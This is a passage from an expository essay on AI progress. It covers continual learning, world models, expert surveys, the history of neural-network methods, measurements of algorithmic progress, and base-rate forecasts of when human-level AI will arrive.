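Sutton considers it a basic defect that a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, because the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to learn what particular clients want, and knowing what the average client wants is a poor substitute.

Continuing to train a network on each new experience often damages what it already knows, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. Its weights are 3 and 0, so it correctly outputs 3 for the inputs (1, 0). It is then trained to output 5 for the inputs (1, 1), for which it currently outputs 3. Changing either weight has the same effect on the error, so gradient descent raises both equally, to 4 and 1. The network now gives the correct output for the new inputs,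 but it outputs 4 instead of 3 for the old ones. Weights of 3 and 2 would have produced the correct output for both.

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about their new company, Oak Lab, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would give each weight its own step size and have the network learn these sizes, so that the weights that old skills depend on would hardly change. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually uses up the variety the network started with. Javed thinks developers could use these methods for language models, but only by training new ones from scratch.

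Some products already learn after release. Javed mentions Cursor, a programming tool whose developers update some of its models with user data. They pool data from many people into large batches, which avoids much of the forgetting but doesn't let one user teach the model something specific. Oak Lab wants to build a network that can learn from a single stream of experience, as a person does. Its founders hope to have much better methods within a couple of years, and eventually a network with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts. Javed says the energy target is impossible with today's memory chips but might be possible in five to ten years.

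### Predicting the results of actions

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the missing ingredient is a *world model*, a system that predicts how the world will change, especially in response to an action. A robot with a good world model could compare the likely results of several movements before trying any of them.

Language models predict words, and many video models predict pixels. LeCun thinks this is a poor way to learn about the physical world, because so much detail is unpredictable. Nobody can say where each leaf on a tree will be one second from now, but it's easy to predict that the tree will still be there.

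His alternative, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* or JEPA, predicts a summary of what comes next. An encoder, *E*, turns a piece of video, *x*, into a list of numbers, and does the same with the piece that follows, *y*. A predictor, *P*, then tries to calculate the second list from the first. Training reduces

error = ‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*(*y*)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted list and the actual one. The encoder can leave out the positions of the leaves, since including them would only make prediction harder. But it could also leave out everything. If it produced the same list for every video, the error would be zero and the network would have learned nothing, so designers have to add safeguards that keep the lists informative.

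Meta trained one version, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. For each task, the system receives a picture of the desired result. It predicts where different movements would lead, picks the one that ends closest to the picture's summary, makes a small movement and repeats the process. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2 could move objects it had never seen before. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, VL-JEPA, a related model for images and text with 1.6 billion weights, performed about as well as the best 2-billion-weight models with roughly a third of the decoding steps.

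These are useful results on short tasks, but they don't show that other designs lack something essential. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in 2026 before it had a product or a research result of its own. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the company is starting with fundamental research, so it may be some time before anyone can judge the idea at scale.

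LeCun's opinion of language models has hardly changed. In early 2025 he said that scaling them up would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling them a dead end in July 2026. He accepts, though, that they have become very good at writing code. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* notes a softer tone in AMI Labs' plans, which present world models as a complement to language models.

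The physical world has been harder for language models than mathematics or programming. Yet the best of them can now control a simulated humanoid fairly well without LeCun's architecture. Even if he is right, the system that reaches human-level intelligence will still be an artificial neural network trained by gradient descent.

### What AI researchers thought in early 2025

People who say that most experts share these doubts usually cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). In that survey, 76 percent of respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

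The survey had 475 respondents. About 20 percent were students, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. They could choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 55 percent answered those on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied systems. The 76 percent is therefore probably a share of fewer than 475 people. If half the respondents answered that question, 76 percent would be about 180 people.

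The wording matters more than the numbers. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, but "scaling up" leaves out new ideas. Someone who expected AGI within five years from a transformer with a better training method could consistently have answered "very unlikely". The result shows that most respondents thought something more than scaling was necessary, but not that they doubted neural networks or expected a long wait.

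The question also doesn't make clear whether current approaches included language models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which had appeared only a few months before the report.

Of the respondents who answered on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. That view looks weaker now, because a few months later language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. Among those who answered on embodied systems, only 35 percent thought artificial evolution was a promising route.

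According to The Decoder, the panel of 24 researchers behind the report also listed weaknesses in several areas, including long-term planning, continual learning and structured memory of past events. Developers have since worked on all three.

### New ingredients or more scale?

Recent models differ from GPT-3 in more than size. The three changes that matter most here are reinforcement learning for reasoning, tool use, and memory. For each, the question is whether a larger GPT-3 trained on more text would have developed the ability by itself.

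Neural networks probably did not lack an essential ingredient for reasoning. To train a model to reason, developers have it write out a series of steps and an answer, and reward it if a program finds the answer correct. Pretraining on more text provides no such check, so this was an addition to the training method, and Sutton and Chollet can fairly say they had asked for this kind of change. But the network is still a transformer, and both the method and the idea of learning from reward are decades old. After adding it, developers improved the results largely by using more computation, as one would expect from *The Bitter Lesson*.

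Tool use is better evidence for Marcus. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result is using explicit symbols and exact rules, and he has counted this as a success for hybrid systems. It fits his 2018 claim that other techniques must supplement deep learning. But he also wanted symbols in the design of the mind, and here they are outside the network, much as a calculator is outside a person's head. Nobody had to build an understanding of programs into these models, which learned to use tools first from human examples and later from the results of running their own code, as Silver and Sutton describe.

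Of the proposed ingredients, memory has changed the least, and learning that continues after release is the most plausibly still missing. Many AI systems now save notes about earlier work and read them back into the model's input. This works well for facts, such as a client's preferences, but less well for skills that are hard to describe. AI researchers had the same difficulty in the 1970s, when they interviewed doctors and turned their answers into hundreds of rules for diagnosing infections. The rules left out any expertise that the doctors couldn't put into words. A language model's notes have a similar limit, unless somebody later trains the model on the experience itself.

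Whether the critics were wrong depends on what they claimed. Nobody has refuted those who said that pretraining alone would not be enough, and developers have adopted their ideas. Those who said that language models could never reason well, or that reasoning would need symbols built into the network, were mistaken. The claim that all neural networks lack something essential has become less plausible each time a network acquired a supposedly impossible ability, though no number of such successes can prove that nothing is missing.

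Critics may count every success as the arrival of their ingredient and every failure as proof that it is absent. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance what a system without the ingredient can't do. The claim that continual learning is essential can be tested this way. If a model with fixed weights and a file of notes could start an unfamiliar job and improve over several months as much as a capable person does, then changing the weights on the job is not essential.

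Researchers made the additions so far within a few years by combining language models with methods that had existed for decades. If the remaining ingredients are like reinforcement learning and tool use, ordinary research should be enough to find them without a vast search.

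## How fast neural-network methods have advanced

Language models depend on several ideas that are decades older than the models. Slow computers held back some of these ideas, a lack of data or of a necessary earlier invention held back others, and researchers were slow to take at least one seriously. These delays help explain the field's pace so far and whether its age helps predict how much more time it needs.

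### From one layer to many

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 was an early network that learned from examples. It switched on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeded a threshold. After a wrong answer, the training rule moved each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Rosenblatt proved that if any setting of the weights could sort the examples correctly, his rule would find one. Sejnowski (2020) recounts in *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence* that digital computers did this arithmetic inefficiently, so Rosenblatt built a machine in which motors adjusted the weights.

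In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what perceptrons can't do. For example, no perceptron can switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on and stay off otherwise. A perceptron switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Call the weights *a* and *b*, and the threshold *t*. With both inputs off, the sum is 0, so *t* must be at least 0 to keep the perceptron off. Either input has to be enough by itself, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*. But then *a* + *b* exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

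A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second result from the first. Minsky and Papert considered such networks but doubted that anyone would find a way to train them. According to Sejnowski, many people treated this doubt as a proof, and researchers abandoned the field until the 1980s.

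It was hard to work out how much an early weight contributed to an error that appears only at the output. *Backpropagation* works this out from the output backward, one layer at a time. Suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 2 and then a weight of 3, giving an output of 6, and the correct output is 5. The squared error is 1, and its slope with respect to the output is 2 × (6 − 5) = 2. The second weight receives a 2 from the first unit, so its slope is 2 × 2 = 4. The slope at the first unit is 2 × 3 = 6, and since that unit's input was 1, the first weight's slope is also 6. The same procedure works for any number of layers, as long as each unit's output changes smoothly with its input. A perceptron's units are either on or off, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

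Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method behind backpropagation in 1970 as a way to analyse rounding errors, and Paul Werbos described its use for training models in a 1974 thesis. Backpropagation became popular only in 1986, after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that it could train the inner layers of a network to represent useful features.

Slow computers can't fully explain the delay in discovering backpropagation. In 1958, the $2 million IBM 704 could do 12,000 multiplications per second. Training a two-layer network on the exactly-one problem might take 5,000 passes through four examples, with about 30 multiplications per example, or 600,000 in all. The IBM 704 could have done that in under a minute. Researchers could therefore have discovered and tested backpropagation in the 1960s, although they could not have used it for much.

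### Pictures, speech and faster chips

In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima described a network that detected the same small patterns anywhere in a picture. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar design with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. Such a *convolutional network* moves a small grid of weights across the picture to detect where a pattern occurs. A layer that connected every pixel of a 100-by-100 picture to each of 10,000 units would need 100 million separate weights, while a 5-by-5 grid shared by all the units needs 25.

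Banks used networks of this kind to read cheques in the 1990s, but most computer-vision researchers preferred other methods for another decade. No Starch Press' *How AI Works* describes an introduction to AI in the late 1980s that covered only symbolic methods, when neural networks were considered marginally useful at best.

The turning point came in 2012, when a convolutional network called AlexNet nearly halved the error rate in the ImageNet contest, which required programs to recognise a thousand kinds of object. Bengio and colleagues attribute the win mainly to the more than a million labelled images that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had collected, and to Alex Krizhevsky's very efficient use of graphics chips (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. They describe the network as basically the kind that LeCun, one of Bengio's co-authors, had been developing for years.

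Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A 1989 workstation that did a million operations per second would have needed about 16,000 years. Even if LeCun's team had known every detail of AlexNet's design then, they could not have trained it until hardware became much faster.

Speech recognition followed a similar course. Earlier researchers had made neural networks competitive by building systems from specialised processors. In 2009, two graduate students with Nvidia GPUs slightly beat the best existing methods on a standard test. By 2012, Google was using such networks for voice search on Android phones.

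AlexNet used units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, an important change that needed no new hardware. Older networks often used units with an S-shaped response, whose slope is at most 1/4. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes together, so ten layers of these units can shrink the signal by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million, before counting the effect of the weights. The simpler units have a slope of 1 whenever they are active. Bengio and colleagues call their success an "unexpected and pleasant surprise". Until then, many researchers had trained deep networks one layer at a time before training the whole, a technique they largely dropped once the simpler units worked. They kept the more general idea of starting with unlabelled data, which became the pretraining of language models.

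### Games, attention and scale

After AlexNet, researchers tried to build networks that could take actions. In 2013, a DeepMind program learned to play Atari games from the screen image, and for several years many laboratories focused on reinforcement learning in games. Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI at the time, told Patel this was "a misstep". He doubted that games would lead to a system that could do an accountant's job, and he thinks people repeatedly tried to build complete agents before they had networks with a good enough understanding of the world.

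Research on games failed as a route to general intelligence, but it produced a tool that became valuable once language models existed. OpenAI tested a reinforcement learning method called PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and later used it to train the first version of ChatGPT.

The language models came from research on translation. Translation systems usually used *LSTMs*, a type of network from 1997 that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Early systems had to fit the whole sentence into that memory. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network look back at every word of the original, a technique called *attention*.

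A transformer computes three lists of numbers for each word, called its query, key and value. It compares a word's query with the keys of the other words and turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to 1. If three words score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The network then averages the three words' values in those proportions and passes the result to the next layer.

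The transformer, introduced in 2017, relied on attention and dropped the LSTM's word-by-word memory. An LSTM can't process the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, but a transformer can process all the words at once during training, which suits GPUs. The transformer's inventors designed it with the available hardware in mind, and within about three years it was standard in language research.

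The next advance was mostly a discovery about existing methods. Sejnowski notes that in the 1980s nobody knew how well neural networks would perform as they grew. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error fell smoothly, by about 11 percent for each tenfold increase in training computation. A company could now estimate the benefit of a large training run before paying for it. Sejnowski's article, published in January 2020, described the largest networks as approaching a billion weights, and GPT-3, released a few months later, had 175 billion.

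Kaplan's team got one important detail wrong: how to divide extra computation between a larger network and more training text. Their formula implied that with 100 times as much computation, developers should make the network nearly 30 times larger but use only 3 or 4 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that size and text should each grow about tenfold. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a model that beat one four times its size trained with about as much computation.

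Reinforcement learning returned to prominence in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a language model trained with it to reason at length before answering. The basic method of adjusting a network to earn more reward dates from at least 1992, but using it this way required pretrained models that succeeded often enough to learn from the rewards. DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months after o1.

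### What each idea waited for

| Idea | First version | Wide use | Years | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights learned from examples | 1958 | 1986 | 28 | No accepted way to train several layers |
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | 16 | Lack of interest, slow computers |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 2012 | 32 | Backpropagation, then data and GPUs |
| Attention | 2014 | about 2018 | 4 | A design that used it efficiently |
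| Transformer | 2017 | about 2020 | 3 | Larger training runs |
| Reward-based training for reasoning | 1992 | 2024 | 32 | Pretrained language models |

"Wide use" is a loose term here, meaning use by researchers in 1986 and use by companies with millions of customers today.

Convolutional networks are the strongest example of hardware limiting progress. Backpropagation depended more on someone inventing it and on people being willing to try it. Reasoning models couldn't be built until other neural networks existed, and those networks depended on the transformer and cheap computing. Insufficient computation was a bottleneck in most of this history, but no single bottleneck explains all of it.

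The recent waits look much shorter, but part of the difference is a selection effect. An idea published in 2017 can appear in the table only if it came into wide use within nine years, so an important idea that will take until 2049 to succeed isn't there yet. Some ideas now spread very quickly, but other good ideas may still go unused for decades.

New abilities spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the leading models on several tests.

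### Measuring the gain from better methods

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much computation it takes to reproduce a fixed result. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. Without better methods, a doubling of chip performance per dollar every two years would have cut the cost only about 11-fold over that period.

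Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated how much language-model methods had improved by fitting a formula to results from hundreds of models. The formula separated the effect of extra computation from that of a later publication date. They found that the computation needed to reach the same performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

Ho's formula assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, but better-funded laboratories tend to have better methods as well as more computation. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that this is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that software improves several-fold a year, because different approaches give rates in that range.

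Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They replaced parts of a small modern transformer with older versions and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than half the computation. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

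They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage increased with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend holds up to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, replacing LSTMs with transformers would give a 352-fold gain. Correcting Kaplan's formula multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and the corrected formula account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

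Measured yearly progress can depend on which design is used for comparison. Suppose a new design's advantage over an old one grows in proportion to *C*^0.35, where *C* is the training computation. If developers use 4.1 times as much computation every year, the advantage grows by a factor of 4.1^0.35, or about 1.64, each year, even if nobody invents anything. Methods then seem to improve by 64 percent a year compared with the old design, but not at all compared with the new one. Gundlach and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern for one type of transformer, with growth of 63 percent a year against LSTMs and none against ordinary transformers.

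Their result is suggestive, but it depends on a long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the training runs to which they apply the trend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also points out that because researchers expected computation to keep growing, they may have found methods that work best at large scale. If computation had stopped growing, they might have found more methods that help small networks.

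Better data may explain much of the remaining gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined network designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, then tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Newer data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, while newer designs and training settings reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The oldest collection contained web pages that Reddit users linked to, while the newest came from a much larger crawl of the web, filtered by a program that predicted which pages would help.

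The two gains overlap. If they were independent, gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, but updating both together improved efficiency by only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The models were also tiny by current standards, and large networks may benefit less from careful filtering. Patel and Han add that much research on design was meant to let developers use more computation rather than less, by preventing large training runs from failing or running out of memory.

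Some of the gain from data may also come from preparing models for the tests. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages, with the later Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably retains more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests that, and Millidge thinks none should. Still, the example shows that a model can become more efficient at the tasks people measure without becoming more efficient at learning in general.

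| Study | What it measured | Total gain | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 44 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 22,000 | 2.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 15 | 1.6 |

The yearly figures are simple averages of the totals, and Ho and colleagues' own yearly estimate is slightly higher, at 2.8. None of these studies covers reasoning models, which, by another estimate, are equivalent to a further tenfold increase in pretraining computation. Ho's best guess for all stages of training combined is about tenfold a year, with a range of twofold to fiftyfold. Cotra's forecast was wrong largely because it assumed much slower growth than that.

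The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents per question. Within 18 months, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

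This measures the cost of running a model, not training it, and also reflects cheaper chips and competition. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Earlier estimates varied widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Rapidly falling prices make existing abilities widely available, but they don't show how soon models will gain new ones.

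### How much work fits into a year

A large share of the neural-network research done in the 83 years since McCulloch and Pitts is recent. The field's main conference, now called NeurIPS, had 600 participants at its first meeting in 1987 and over 14,000 in 2019, according to Sejnowski. That is an average growth of about 10 percent a year. If attendance had grown steadily at that rate, the last seven of those 32 years would account for about half of all attendance. Attendance is only a rough measure of research effort, since many participants come to recruit or to learn.

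Training computation is even more concentrated in recent years. Grok 4's training in 2025 used about a billion times as much computation as AlexNet's in 2012, which works out to roughly fivefold growth a year. When a quantity grows that fast, the latest year accounts for 80 percent of the total so far, and the latest two years for 96 percent. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though much of that pays for serving customers.

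Counting calendar years therefore makes the field look slower than it is. For most of the 83 years, it had few researchers and no computers that could have trained even AlexNet. But if steady progress depends on computation growing fivefold every year, progress may slow when companies can no longer afford the increase.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said that shortages of memory chips were limiting the pace of progress (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He also regretted that companies were publishing less of their research, which could mean that new ideas take longer to be used elsewhere. The transformer, for example, spread quickly partly because Google had published it.

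### Whether AI now speeds up AI research

The field would need fewer people if AI systems did more of the research, and they already write much of the code. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 75 percent in 2026. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday.

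These figures measure activity, and faster coding does not necessarily make research as a whole much faster. If coding takes 30 percent of the time needed to develop a model, even instant coding would make development only 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70 percent of the work would remain. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs, improved one step in training Gemini by 23 percent but shortened the training by only about 1 percent, because the step was a small part of the whole.

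Google DeepMind reported no significant overall speed-up in its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon (iXBT, 2026, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*). It based this conclusion on a survey of 12 senior staff, supported by other data. AI wrote over 75 percent of production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human input. An internal index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30 percent increase in pace was not statistically significant.

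In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, was more positive. He said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). His statement doesn't strictly contradict the October report, because the company released more models in between, and AI can contribute a lot without making overall progress noticeably faster. The October report is still better evidence, since it gives measurements and Kavukcuoglu was promoting the company's products. But a survey of 12 people and a few months of test scores could easily miss a modest speed-up.

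Public discoveries suggest that any speed-up varies by task. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that people were discovering software vulnerabilities much faster and mathematical results somewhat faster, but it found no dramatic acceleration in the discovery of optimisations. Finding more efficient ways to train a network is closer to that last category. However, AI companies may be keeping their best optimisations secret.

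In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of what models can do may not show how far companies have automated their research. They propose tracking other figures, such as the share of the research budget that goes to computing and equipment rather than people.

Even fully automating AI research might not make progress accelerate indefinitely. That depends on how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. If the number is above one, and more efficient software means proportionally more AI researchers, each doubling will come sooner than the last, but if it is below one, each will take longer. Epoch AI reports that existing estimates fall on both sides of one. Those estimates mostly ignore the possibility that the best methods help only at large scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about that,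 automated researchers will still have to wait for more chips, both to recognise such methods and to benefit from them.

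## Estimating the time left from the time already spent

Some forecasters set aside the progress described so far and estimate the probability of human-level AI in the coming decades using only the fact that people have tried to build it for about 70 years without clearly succeeding. This estimate is rough, and it depends much more on how hard one expected the task to be before anyone started than on how young the field is.

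### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before any sunrise is observed, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises, the chance of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2), so after three sunrises it is 4/5. The formula works as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before starting to count.

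For AI, each year is a trial that could have produced human-level intelligence but did not. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). People usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so *n* is now 70 and the chance for next year is 1/72. The chance of failure in all of the next 20 years is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91 = 71/91

because each numerator cancels the denominator of the fraction just before it, leaving only the first numerator and the last denominator. That is 78 percent, so the chance of success by 2046 is 22 percent. It reaches 50 percent after 71 years. In other words, Laplace's rule implies that the remaining wait is as likely as not to be longer than the wait so far.

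Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, argues that this calculation is seriously flawed because Laplace's rule starts with a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. If each month counts as a trial, the starting chance of success within ten years is 99 percent. Seventy years of failure lower the estimate, but the high starting point still leaves it too high.

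### A less optimistic starting point

Davidson's solution is to choose the first-year chance by looking at other difficult projects. If that chance is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson's central choice for *N* is 300, which gives a probability of 20/(300 + 70 + 20 − 1), or about 5 percent, for the next 20 years.

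He chose 300 after several comparisons. Scientific fields had taken a median of 75 years to achieve eleven ambitious goals. That list left out goals that were never achieved, so he lowered the chance for AI to 25 percent in the first 100 years, which corresponds to a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. Well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, though he doubted that building AI is much like proving a theorem. He considered anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable and described all his arguments for these numbers as fairly weak.

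The table shows the chance of success in the next 20 years for different first-year chances and starting dates. McCulloch and Pitts published their model of neurons in 1943, and Davidson estimates that computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable around 2000.

| First-year chance | Counting from 1943 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 19% | 22% | 43% |
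| 1 in 100 | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| 1 in 300 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

In the lower rows, the starting date hardly matters. For someone who expected the work to take centuries, 70 years of failure only lowers the estimated yearly chance of success from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Anyone who thinks human-level AI is very unlikely in the next few decades therefore needs a reason other than the lack of success so far.

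If the count started with the first nervous systems, it would include 600 million years of failure, and Laplace's rule would give a chance of about 1 in 30 million for the next 20 years. But for nearly all of that time, nobody was trying to build AI. Davidson considered a milder version of this problem, in which the count starts in 5000 BC on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work. When he weighted each year by its technological progress, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 139 modern years.

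### Counting research instead of years

A calendar year is a poor unit if far more research happens in some years than in others. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total time researchers have spent on AI. He assumed that a typical field grows by 4.3 percent a year and that the 1 in 300 estimate suits such a field. By comparison, the number of AI papers was growing by about 11 percent a year.

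Growth of 11 percent contains about 10.5 steps of 1 percent, while growth of 4.3 percent contains 4.2, so each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 typical years. The 70 failed years then count as 174, and the next 20 count as 50. The chance of success by 2046 rises to 50/(299 + 174 + 50), or just under 10 percent. Because the starting chance is so low, the extra failures reduce the estimate only a little, while the extra future attempts raise it almost in proportion.

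Davidson's third unit is a 1 percent increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition, or about 5.5 doublings, over a period when AI research roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treated five doublings of computation as equivalent to about one doubling of research. In a typical field, research takes 16.5 years to double.

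He started from the computation that one dollar would have bought in 1956. The computation used in the largest training run doubled about 69 times from that amount to Grok 4, which is equivalent to 228 typical years. If it now doubles every year, the next 20 years are equivalent to another 66 typical years, and the chance of success by 2046 is about 11 percent. If it kept growing fivefold a year, the chance would be about 22 percent, but nobody could afford such growth for that long.

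Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In his final estimate, he combined the three units, allowed for a later starting date and gave a 10 percent initial weight to AGI being impossible. He arrived at an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent by 2036.

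### What a count of failures leaves out

Davidson compares his method to going into isolation in 1956 and learning each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI still did not exist. The method counts each year without AGI as one failure, whether programs could barely recognise a handwritten digit that year or won medals in mathematics. In 2021 he thought that ignoring how capable AI systems were made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. Given what today's systems can do, it probably makes those estimates too low.

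The method also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, although a project with many necessary steps is very unlikely to succeed in its first year. Davidson tested a version with ten steps that had to happen in order. Its yearly chance of success started much lower, but after about 50 years it was within a factor of two of the simple version's. This result holds only if both versions give the same chance of success within the first 100 years, and if we don't know how many steps remain. But we do know something about which steps are complete, and a good forecast should use it.

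Hanson tried this method in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012) by asking experienced AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own branch of the field had covered in the past 20 years, and whether progress was speeding up. He wanted them to judge each branch as people had conceived of it 20 years earlier, so that they couldn't redefine it around its successes. His own answer was 5 to 10 percent, without noticeable acceleration, and he concluded that human-level ability was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

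He kept adding answers until 2017. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* counts about 15 experts in all. The last column below assumes progress continues at the same average rate.

| Branch | Year of answer | Distance covered in 20 years | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 years |
| Language | 2013 | 20% | 80 years |
| Robotic grasping | 2014 | under 1% | over 1,980 years |
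| Language | 2016 | 10% | 180 years |

The estimates for language now look wrong, because ten years after the last of them, language models translate, summarise and answer questions better than most people can. The estimate for robots looks less wrong, since they still handle objects more clumsily than people do, but hardly anyone now expects them to need another two thousand years.

If progress builds on itself, assuming a constant rate overestimates the time left. Suppose a branch's ability doubles every five years, and human level is 256 times its starting point. After 20 years, its ability is 16 times its starting point, so it has covered about 6 percent of the distance to human level. It would need another 320 years at a constant rate, but only 20 if it keeps doubling.

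Hanson also asked whether progress had accelerated. Most of the early respondents had noticed no acceleration, but four experts who answered between 2014 and 2016 reported some, and three of them placed it in the previous few years. That was soon after AlexNet's success in 2012. An average over 20 years hides such a recent change. The method also treats the branches of AI as separate, whereas language models advanced many of them at once.

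### Predictions that came too early and too late

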